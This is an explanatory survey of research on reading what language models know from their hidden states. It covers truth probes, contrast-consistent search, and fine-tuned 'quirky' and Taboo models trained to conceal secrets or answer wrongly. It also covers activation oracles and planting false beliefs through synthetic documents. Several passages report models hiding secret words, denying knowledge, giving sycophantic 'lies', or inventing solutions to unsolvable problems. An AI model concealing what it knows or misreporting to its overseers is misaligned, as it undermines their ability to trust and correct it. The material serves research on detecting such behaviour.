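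Their second theorem concerns probes that give intermediate probabilities. Any such probe can be changed to sort the questions in any other way without changing its loss, under a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. This is done by replacing both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value on every question where the probe disagrees with the new sorting.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to compute them from real hidden states, and training might not find them. The researchers tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance on the reviews. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting weights,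 separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the researchers added the opinion of an expert called Alice to the prompt, choosing it at random for each review. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, Alice classified short texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt showed examples of this but not her answer to the question being tested. On texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but CCS stayed fairly accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly answered correctly.

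A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answers. CCS found a different property, which may not have been Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film experiment, the CCS probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer.

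Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS agrees closely with a method that ignores consistency and picks the direction along which the paired states differ most. This suggests that CCS finds whatever is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, "Yes" versus "No", but that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency conditions to have the same problem, because a model that can simulate many people may represent what each of them believes, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts.

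### Statements that contain "not"

Labels rule out "Banana" but leave other possibilities open. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks on hidden states from LLaMA 30b to classify statements as true or false, following a method Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published earlier that year. They tested these probes on a subject missing from the training data, then on negated statements about the same subject, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in percent at layer 56 of 60. Guessing would score about 50.

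| Training statements | Science | Negated science | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on other subjects | 82.1 | 37.3 | 76.6 | 46.0 |
| As above, plus affirmative statements on the tested subject and negated ones on the other | – | 56.8 | – | 62.9 |

CCS did no better on this model. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, and it could not have scored below 50 because researchers can choose the labelling afterwards. In two of the three layers tested, it had mostly learned to detect negation. At layer 56, it gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, which nearly minimizes the loss.

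Levinstein and Herrmann point out that requiring consistency doesn't exclude properties that merely coincide with truth in a training set. For example, being true and commonly believed meets the requirement, because the probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it always sum to one.

The accuracy of 37.3 percent is informative because it is below chance, which suggests that the probe relied on something that negation reverses. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark proposed one candidate, a feature for close association. "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not". In this invented example, g is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, s is 1 when the sentence pairs things that belong together and −1 when it doesn't, and a probe computes g + 2s:

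| Statement | g | s | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia. | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia. | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe is right about both affirmative statements and wrong about both negated ones. Affirmative examples can't reveal the mistake, because g and s always agree on them. Once the training data include negated statements, only g predicts all the labels. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler described truth in language models using two such directions, a general one that works for both kinds of statement and a polarity-sensitive one that reverses when the statement contains "not".

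### Truth directions that transfer

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to the early failures by testing LLaMA-2 models on simpler data. They wrote sets of short, unambiguous statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negated versions of some sets. The directions that separated true statements from false ones were often, but not always, aligned between sets. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, these directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model.

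The negated sets also helped distinguish truth from likely wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth correlated at −0.63 with the probability of the text, so a probe that tracked likely text would usually get them wrong. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by steering its activations along the directions they had found.

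Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this a classifier could achieve without the language model. The classifier saw only short sequences of letters and words from each statement. When it was trained and tested on number comparisons of the same kind, it was right 97 to 99 percent of the time, so a probe's success there means little. Transfer to another set is a harder test, because wording learned from one set is rarely useful in the next. The table compares this classifier with Marks and Tegmark's published probes, in percent:

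| Training set | Test set | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities, affirmative only | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes detect something more general than wording, since number comparisons and Spanish translations have no obvious common feature apart from being true or false. The last two rows show how much this generality depends on pairing opposite kinds of statement in training. A classifier that learns to treat a big first number as a sign of truth from "larger than" statements will be wrong about every "smaller than" statement, and the probe of the 13-billion-parameter model did almost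 as badly.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model might develop a general truth direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which helped it predict what came next. In such text, however, a statement's truth also indicates how reliable its source is, so a direction learned this way could represent either the truth of the statement or the reliability of the source.

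A newer version of CCS also tests how probes respond to opposites. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, AAAI 2026) applied it to 16 models, using pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as a stereotype about women and its denial. The paper's contradiction index adds the probability of accepting both statements to the probability of rejecting both. If a probe gives the safe statement 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the larger models' scores much more than rephrasing did, so their probes were responding to the negation.

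This doesn't answer Farquhar and colleagues. Denying a claim also tends to reverse its social acceptability, so a probe for acceptability could pass the same test. Sadiekh and colleagues say they aim to evaluate consistency, not to improve probing.

### Layers, instructions and harder questions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements correctly.

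Bürger's two directions help describe the change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction account describes a stage in the model's processing. But the choice of layer can't explain every failure on negated statements, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. Their model was older and their statements were more varied, and either could explain the difference in results.

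Transfer also failed on harder questions. A probe trained on two-city statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain information about whether those statements were true, in a form the first probe couldn't detect. Even probes trained on two-operation equations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three operations. In such cases the model may not have computed the answer, so there may be no knowledge for a probe to find.

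When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts also changed, becoming almost perpendicular to the old ones. Yet the question made probes transfer better between subjects. Without it, a probe trained at layer 25 on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities. With it, the average AUROC was 0.96. Asking the model to judge correctness may therefore make it compute something that it doesn't compute when it only reads a statement.

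### Several kinds of truth in a larger model

Orgad and colleagues' probes, which predict whether a model's own answers are wrong, seem to detect different signals for different skills. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues found that such probes failed to transfer between domains and that the directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, as Armstrong and colleagues later found for two sets of questions. But the correctness of an answer the model has just written is a different property from the truth of a statement it has read. A probe for wrong answers might pick up signs of uncertain recall in one task and of careless arithmetic in another, even if the model represents the truth of simple statements in the same way throughout.

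Ying and colleagues tested transfer on Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Poulis and colleagues used. They trained probes on five kinds of statements: those true by definition, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two sets of what the researchers call lies.

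In the first set, the model answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again after reading that the user was an expert who favoured a different answer. If it switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted this as a sycophantic lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may have changed its mind in some of these cases, and a truth probe would then have no lie to detect. In the second set, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the user's expectations and counted as lies. On these reversed labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0 and one that tracked what the user expected would score close to 1, so a score near 0.5 fits neither.

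A single probe trained on all the sets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of both. After erasing directions from the hidden states and retraining the probes, they also found directions that worked for some kinds of truth but not others.

The joint probe could succeed even if the model had no general representation of truth. If the model stored the truth of facts on one coordinate and sycophancy on another, the probe could add the two and do well on both, even if the model never combined them. The researchers' steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with this. Shifting the model along specialised directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions on average, while shifting it along the general direction slightly reduced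 it. The researchers suggest that probes may build general directions out of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones affect the output.

Their analysis also shows why probes with perpendicular directions can still classify statements the same way. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 3) and another (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the second coordinate is the same for every statement, both probes rank the statements identically. When Ying and colleagues weighted each coordinate by how much it varied in the test data, similarity between probes explained 98 percent of the variation in how well they transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity.

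### Knowing that a problem has no solution, and saying so

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) looked for separate directions for what a model knows and what it says. They gave seven models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170 when asked how many licence plates have two letters that are both different and the same.

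For each model, the researchers trained a "knowledge" probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a "verbalisation" probe to predict whether the model's response would treat it as solvable. Both worked better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87 for knowledge and 0.83 to 0.94 for verbalisation. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, so the directions partly overlapped. On the licence plate problem, the knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verbalisation probe predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

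The directions were bound to differ somewhat because the two probes used different labels, which disagreed whenever a model invented a solution. The effects of changing the prompt are more informative. When the researchers warned Gemma 4 31B that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalisation probe's classification changed in 55.2 percent of cases, and only the knowledge probe's changed in 8.4 percent. We would expect this if the warning mostly changed what the model would say.

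But the "knowledge" labels record whether the problem was solvable, not whether the model had noticed. A probe could score well by detecting odd phrasing left over from the editing, and a warning would have little effect on that probe either. In two Qwen models, shifting the hidden states along the knowledge direction made the model more likely to call problems unsolvable. When Xiros and colleagues did the same in Llama and Gemma, the hidden states shifted as intended, but the models declined problems no more often than before. There is therefore no evidence that the direction affects what those two models say.

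### Three explanations of disagreement

When two truth probes disagree, the reason may be that at least one of them is poor. If so, the disagreement should shrink as researchers improve the probes, for instance by training on more varied statements, choosing a better layer and checking that the probes aren't responding to wording. Disagreements over negation mostly fit this pattern. They shrink when the training data include negated statements, and in at least some models they disappear in later layers. This explanation would be less plausible if carefully trained probes still disagreed on new statements, however much training data they had.

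Another possibility is that both probes are accurate but measure different properties. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but many people believe it, and a character in the prompt may have just asserted it. To find out which property a probe tracks, researchers need statements that have some of these properties but not others. If each probe still tracks its own property on such statements, and shifting the hidden states along each probe's direction changes a different kind of output, then the model represents several properties and the probes don't contradict each other. The experiments with Alice meet the first condition, since one probe tracks the reviews and another tracks something related to her opinion. The solvability study tests both conditions, but its interventions worked in only some of the models. Researchers can also train a model to answer falsely in one context,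 so that they know in advance where its answers should differ from what it learned.

If the probes disagree because they detect distinct properties, "What does the model know?" may still have a definite answer once someone specifies which property counts as knowledge. Researchers want to find what the model itself treats as true, which can differ from a probe's labels because those record the truth as people see it and the model may be mistaken. If no single direction captures this across subjects, the model would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, and the question might need a separate answer for each subject.

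The remaining explanation is that there is no single fact about what the model takes to be true. Two probes would support this if they passed every available test, including tests on negated statements, comparisons with wording alone and interventions on the output, yet classified the same statement in the same prompt differently. Showing that directions change with the prompt isn't enough, because the model may be in a different state after each prompt, with a definite fact about each. Most of these studies couldn't reveal such a disagreement between probes, because they report each probe's accuracy across a whole set of statements. Two probes that are each right 90 percent of the time could agree on every statement or disagree on as many as one in five. Farquhar and colleagues counted agreement statement by statement, but they compared two unsupervised methods that can both pick out a prominent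 feature instead of truth.

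## Tests with planted knowledge and with readouts that answer in words

When two probes disagree, researchers usually have no independent record of what the model knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked in Claude's hidden states for signs that it suspected it was being tested. They acknowledge that they couldn't check the results against the truth, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting knowledge. They train a model so that they know in advance what it has learned and when its answers will conceal it, then score readouts against the known answer.

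### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and trained eight models on each set, for a total of 96. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 25 + 31 = 66. He decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by looking for words such as "not". He also takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital, so he would choose New York City over Albany as the capital of New York State.

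The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. A probe could learn to track either one, much as honest and imitating reporters can earn the same rewards in training. Bob's prompts separate the two. To score a probe there, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it closed:

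share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers in his prompts. Logistic regression on the hidden states for both possible answers was the best of seven methods, recovering 89 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the researchers trained it on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75 percent, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

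In the middle layers, probes usually tracked the truth, but in later layers they sometimes followed Bob. The later layers still contained the correct answers, since a probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 at the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The late probes had failed because they learned to track the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where a probe's performance on the kind of prompt it was trained on is close to its best at any layer. This rule needs no answers from Bob's prompts, although they proposed it after seeing that middle layers worked better.

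Contrast-consistent search, which looks for consistent answers without using labels, rarely followed Bob but recovered only 54 percent of the gap on his hard questions. Training it on all the questions, as its inventors intended, reduced the recovered share to 15 percent.

A model presumably has to work out the true sum before it can give Bob's answer, which would explain why a probe can find the true sum. But Bob's rule for pairs of sentences requires only a search for negative words, and the best probe still recovered 86 percent of the gap on hard questions of that kind, compared with 81 percent for addition. The models seem to work out the right answer even when Bob's rule doesn't require it. The questions about capitals were uninformative because the models had trouble learning Bob's mistake, which left almost no gap to recover between the floor of 0.89 and the ceiling of 0.93.

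### A secret word

Mallen and colleagues mainly trained models to answer wrongly, whereas Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted the hidden knowledge itself in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

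The researchers then tried to recover each word using ten prompts per model. For the logit lens, they averaged each possible word's probability at layer 32 over the model's whole response, excluding words the model had written. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the most active features at the same layer.

| Method | Word found at least once in ten tries (percent of models) | Correct guesses (percent) |
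|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is", before the game | 15 | 2 |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70 | 57.5 |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35 | 16.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35 | 12 |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55 | 35 |

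Both hidden-state methods did better than asking directly, but reading the hints worked better still. If the output baseline includes everything a reader can infer from the model's hints, the word is hardly hidden. The researchers also chose layer 32 because the secret word often showed up there, and someone who didn't already know the word couldn't have chosen the layer this way.

In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added models with two other secrets. One follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding, and the other gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the Taboo models to give hints about any word, and the models hinted at the secret word about as reliably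 as the original model did when its prompt contained the word.

The most effective method was again to write the beginning of a reply, or of the user's next message, and let the model continue. This revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. Methods that read hidden states were less effective. When prompts asked for the Taboo word directly, almost no method revealed it. The researchers note that a model can refuse such a request without using its secret. The word may then be stored in the weights but absent from the hidden states, so a readout that correctly finds no trace of it there would wrongly suggest that the model never learned it.

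The training data also affected the results. Cywiński and colleagues report that in an earlier draft of the follow-up, the Taboo models were trained without any unrelated conversations, which biased their activations towards the secret and made the hidden-state methods unrealistically effective. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten unrelated examples for every one involving the secret.

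### Asking a hidden state a question

Other readouts answer in words. In Patchscopes, a researcher copies a hidden state from the target model into a second language model that is processing another prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and reads the second model's completion. This needs no training if the two models are copies of each other. In LatentQA, researchers train the second model, called the describer, on questions that are often about the system prompt, the instructions an assistant receives before a conversation starts.

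Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Their describers, which they call activation oracles, also learn to answer yes-or-no questions about texts and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose hidden states they receive. To put a target's hidden state v into the oracle, the researchers add it to the oracle's own hidden state h at a placeholder token:

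new state = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the added vector always has the same length as h. The oracle is trained on the original target model and then used on fine-tuned copies of it without further training. On the Taboo models from the follow-up, an oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used hidden states. On the encoded instructions, an oracle scored 59 percent and the best such earlier method scored 52 percent.

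### Who knew the answer?

Barez and colleagues warned that a describer may reconstruct the input text and answer from that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that someone can get only by looking inside the target, not from its input.

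The first test used the sort of question that earlier researchers had used to evaluate describers, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained on LatentQA answered 64 percent correctly from the target's hidden states, and Patchscopes answered 38 percent correctly. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the text also got 64 percent. With a Ministral model, the text alone did better than either method. Access to the hidden states gave no advantage over the text, so the hidden states deserve no credit for the correct answers.

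The text-only model had the advantage of being given the exact words. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model to reconstruct the text from hidden states, and had a language model answer from the reconstruction. When they used the hidden states of all the tokens, this method did about as well as the LatentQA describer on most kinds of question. A describer could therefore get its score by recovering the input text, although the result doesn't prove that it does.

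For a stricter test, they fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. In the basic version of this test, PersonaQA, the facts fit what someone might guess from a name, such as the person's country. A second version shuffles the facts among the people, and a third uses invented names and invented facts. The table shows how often each method gave the right favourite music genre, in percent:

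| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA describer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 9 | 37 | 33 |
| Shuffled facts | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Invented names and facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patchscopes had an easier task than the others because it produced one output for each layer of the describer, and only one had to be right. On the invented facts, both methods scored zero for every attribute. For a target that had learned the shuffled facts, the describers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so the describers were relying on their own associations with the names.

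The hidden states did contain the information. In a larger version of the test with invented facts, a linear probe trained on 160 people and tested on 40 others was right 25 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Patchscopes and a LatentQA describer scored zero, even though the researchers had first taught the LatentQA describer facts of the same kind. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, since it chose from up to ten answers while the describers had to produce the word. But it shows that a describer's failure is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

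Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test and got better results. Their oracles for open models named about 14 percent of the facts, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained describer, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 named 35 percent. They also found that the target models' knowledge was brittle. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. If one of these models can name Maria Silva's favourite food but can't say whether it is pizza, an oracle's failure to name the food may be due as much to the target as to the oracle.

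### Same words, different hidden states

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) compares hidden states from identical words in different situations. A reasoning model received either a complete problem or one with necessary information missing. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases that appeared in its responses to both, such as "No, because it's a", and asked an oracle whether anything was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict for both situations in 53 of the 54 cases, as we would expect if it were mostly reading the words. The test assumes that the hidden states at those phrases still contained information about whether the problem was complete.

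Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that scoring explains much of the oracles' poor performance on some tasks. Some oracles answer "No" to nearly every question but give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a test of whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, an oracle had chance-level accuracy (0.50) but an AUROC of 0.83. The same readout of the same hidden states therefore looks useless or fairly good depending on whether the researcher counts its correct answers or ranks its probabilities. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUROC in their sycophancy test, and the oracle scored only 0.60.

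Bauer and colleagues also found that agreement among repeated answers helps identify the reliable ones. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained.

The best evidence that a verbal readout can convey more than the prompt comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four models so that each copy concealed a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then gave the copies identical prompts containing none of these words, and used natural language autoencoders trained only on the original models to describe the copies' hidden states. The descriptions included the copy's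 secret word at 12 to 25 percent of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The prompts and the autoencoder were the same for all three copies of a model, so the differences in the descriptions must have come from the hidden states.

Descriptions can still leave out information that a probe finds. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran each question again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. This established a fact about the model's processing without fine-tuning to plant it. A linear probe detected the hint's influence in the hidden states, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers of the descriptions recovered little of what the probe found.

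Denamganaï also proves that accurate reconstruction of the hidden states cannot show whether a natural language autoencoder's descriptions are true. Suppose the describer always swapped the names "Sydney" and "Canberra", and the reconstructing model swapped them back. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but the descriptions would mislead anyone who read them literally.

An oracle may contain information it fails to report. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that could not name a concept, although a linear probe could still find it in their own middle layers. Disabling some of the later layers restored the answer, so the problem was in how the oracles turned the information into words.

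### What planted knowledge can prove

The planted cases make it hard to deny that there is sometimes a fact about what a model knows beyond what it says. A Taboo model won't state its secret word when asked, but its hints, its completions of "My secret word is", the logit lens and trained describers can all point to the same word. The same readout gives different words for copies with other secrets. The simplest explanation of this agreement is that the model has a secret word it doesn't state, and this explanation doesn't depend on choosing one special method.

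But the main accounts of knowledge differ least in these cases. A Taboo model's secret word shapes its hints, so the word affects the model's later computation and belongs in any good interpretation of its behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues used this kind of effect to confirm that their models had learned the secrets, and Mallen and colleagues could see their models answer correctly on Alice's prompts. Claims about latent knowledge are more controversial when a probe finds something that no behaviour reveals. Researchers can't easily plant an example of that, because without a behavioural effect they would have to rely on a probe to confirm that the model had learned it, and they would then be assuming that the probe was right.

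Training a model on a claim also doesn't guarantee that the model will believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Editing particular weights didn't produce beliefs that carried over to related tasks. Putting a claim in the prompt did, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with a claim worked best. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, would use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. For many plausible claims, the model's hidden states also resembled those for facts it had learned in ordinary training.

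Results were mixed for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A researcher who checked only the physics problems would have concluded that the training had planted the belief. Probes also distinguished such claims from genuine knowledge. So even when researchers know exactly what they trained a model on, there may be no simple answer to whether it believes the claim, and a mixed result shouldn't count against a readout.

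How knowledge is planted can also affect how easily readouts find it. Mallen and colleagues' best probe recovered 76 percent of the gap on hard questions when they fine-tuned the models by adding a small set of weights, and 69 percent when they updated all the weights. With more varied question wording, contrast-consistent search fell from 67 percent to about zero in one model, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87 to 83 percent. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that secrets that arise over several stages of training may be more spread out in the network and harder to extract.

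*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models that their developers trained to censor political topics, so the researchers did not have to plant knowledge artificially. Qwen3 models often make false claims about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. When asked to judge their own responses, the models detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate.

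These results make it more likely that readouts can work on knowledge from ordinary training. But nobody has a record of what the censored models learned. Casademunt and colleagues took their correct answers from another company's model, and they infer that a Qwen model has the relevant knowledge because some of its responses are true. Those responses are good evidence that the model knows something about Tiananmen, but they don't establish which of the test's more than 1,500 facts it knows.
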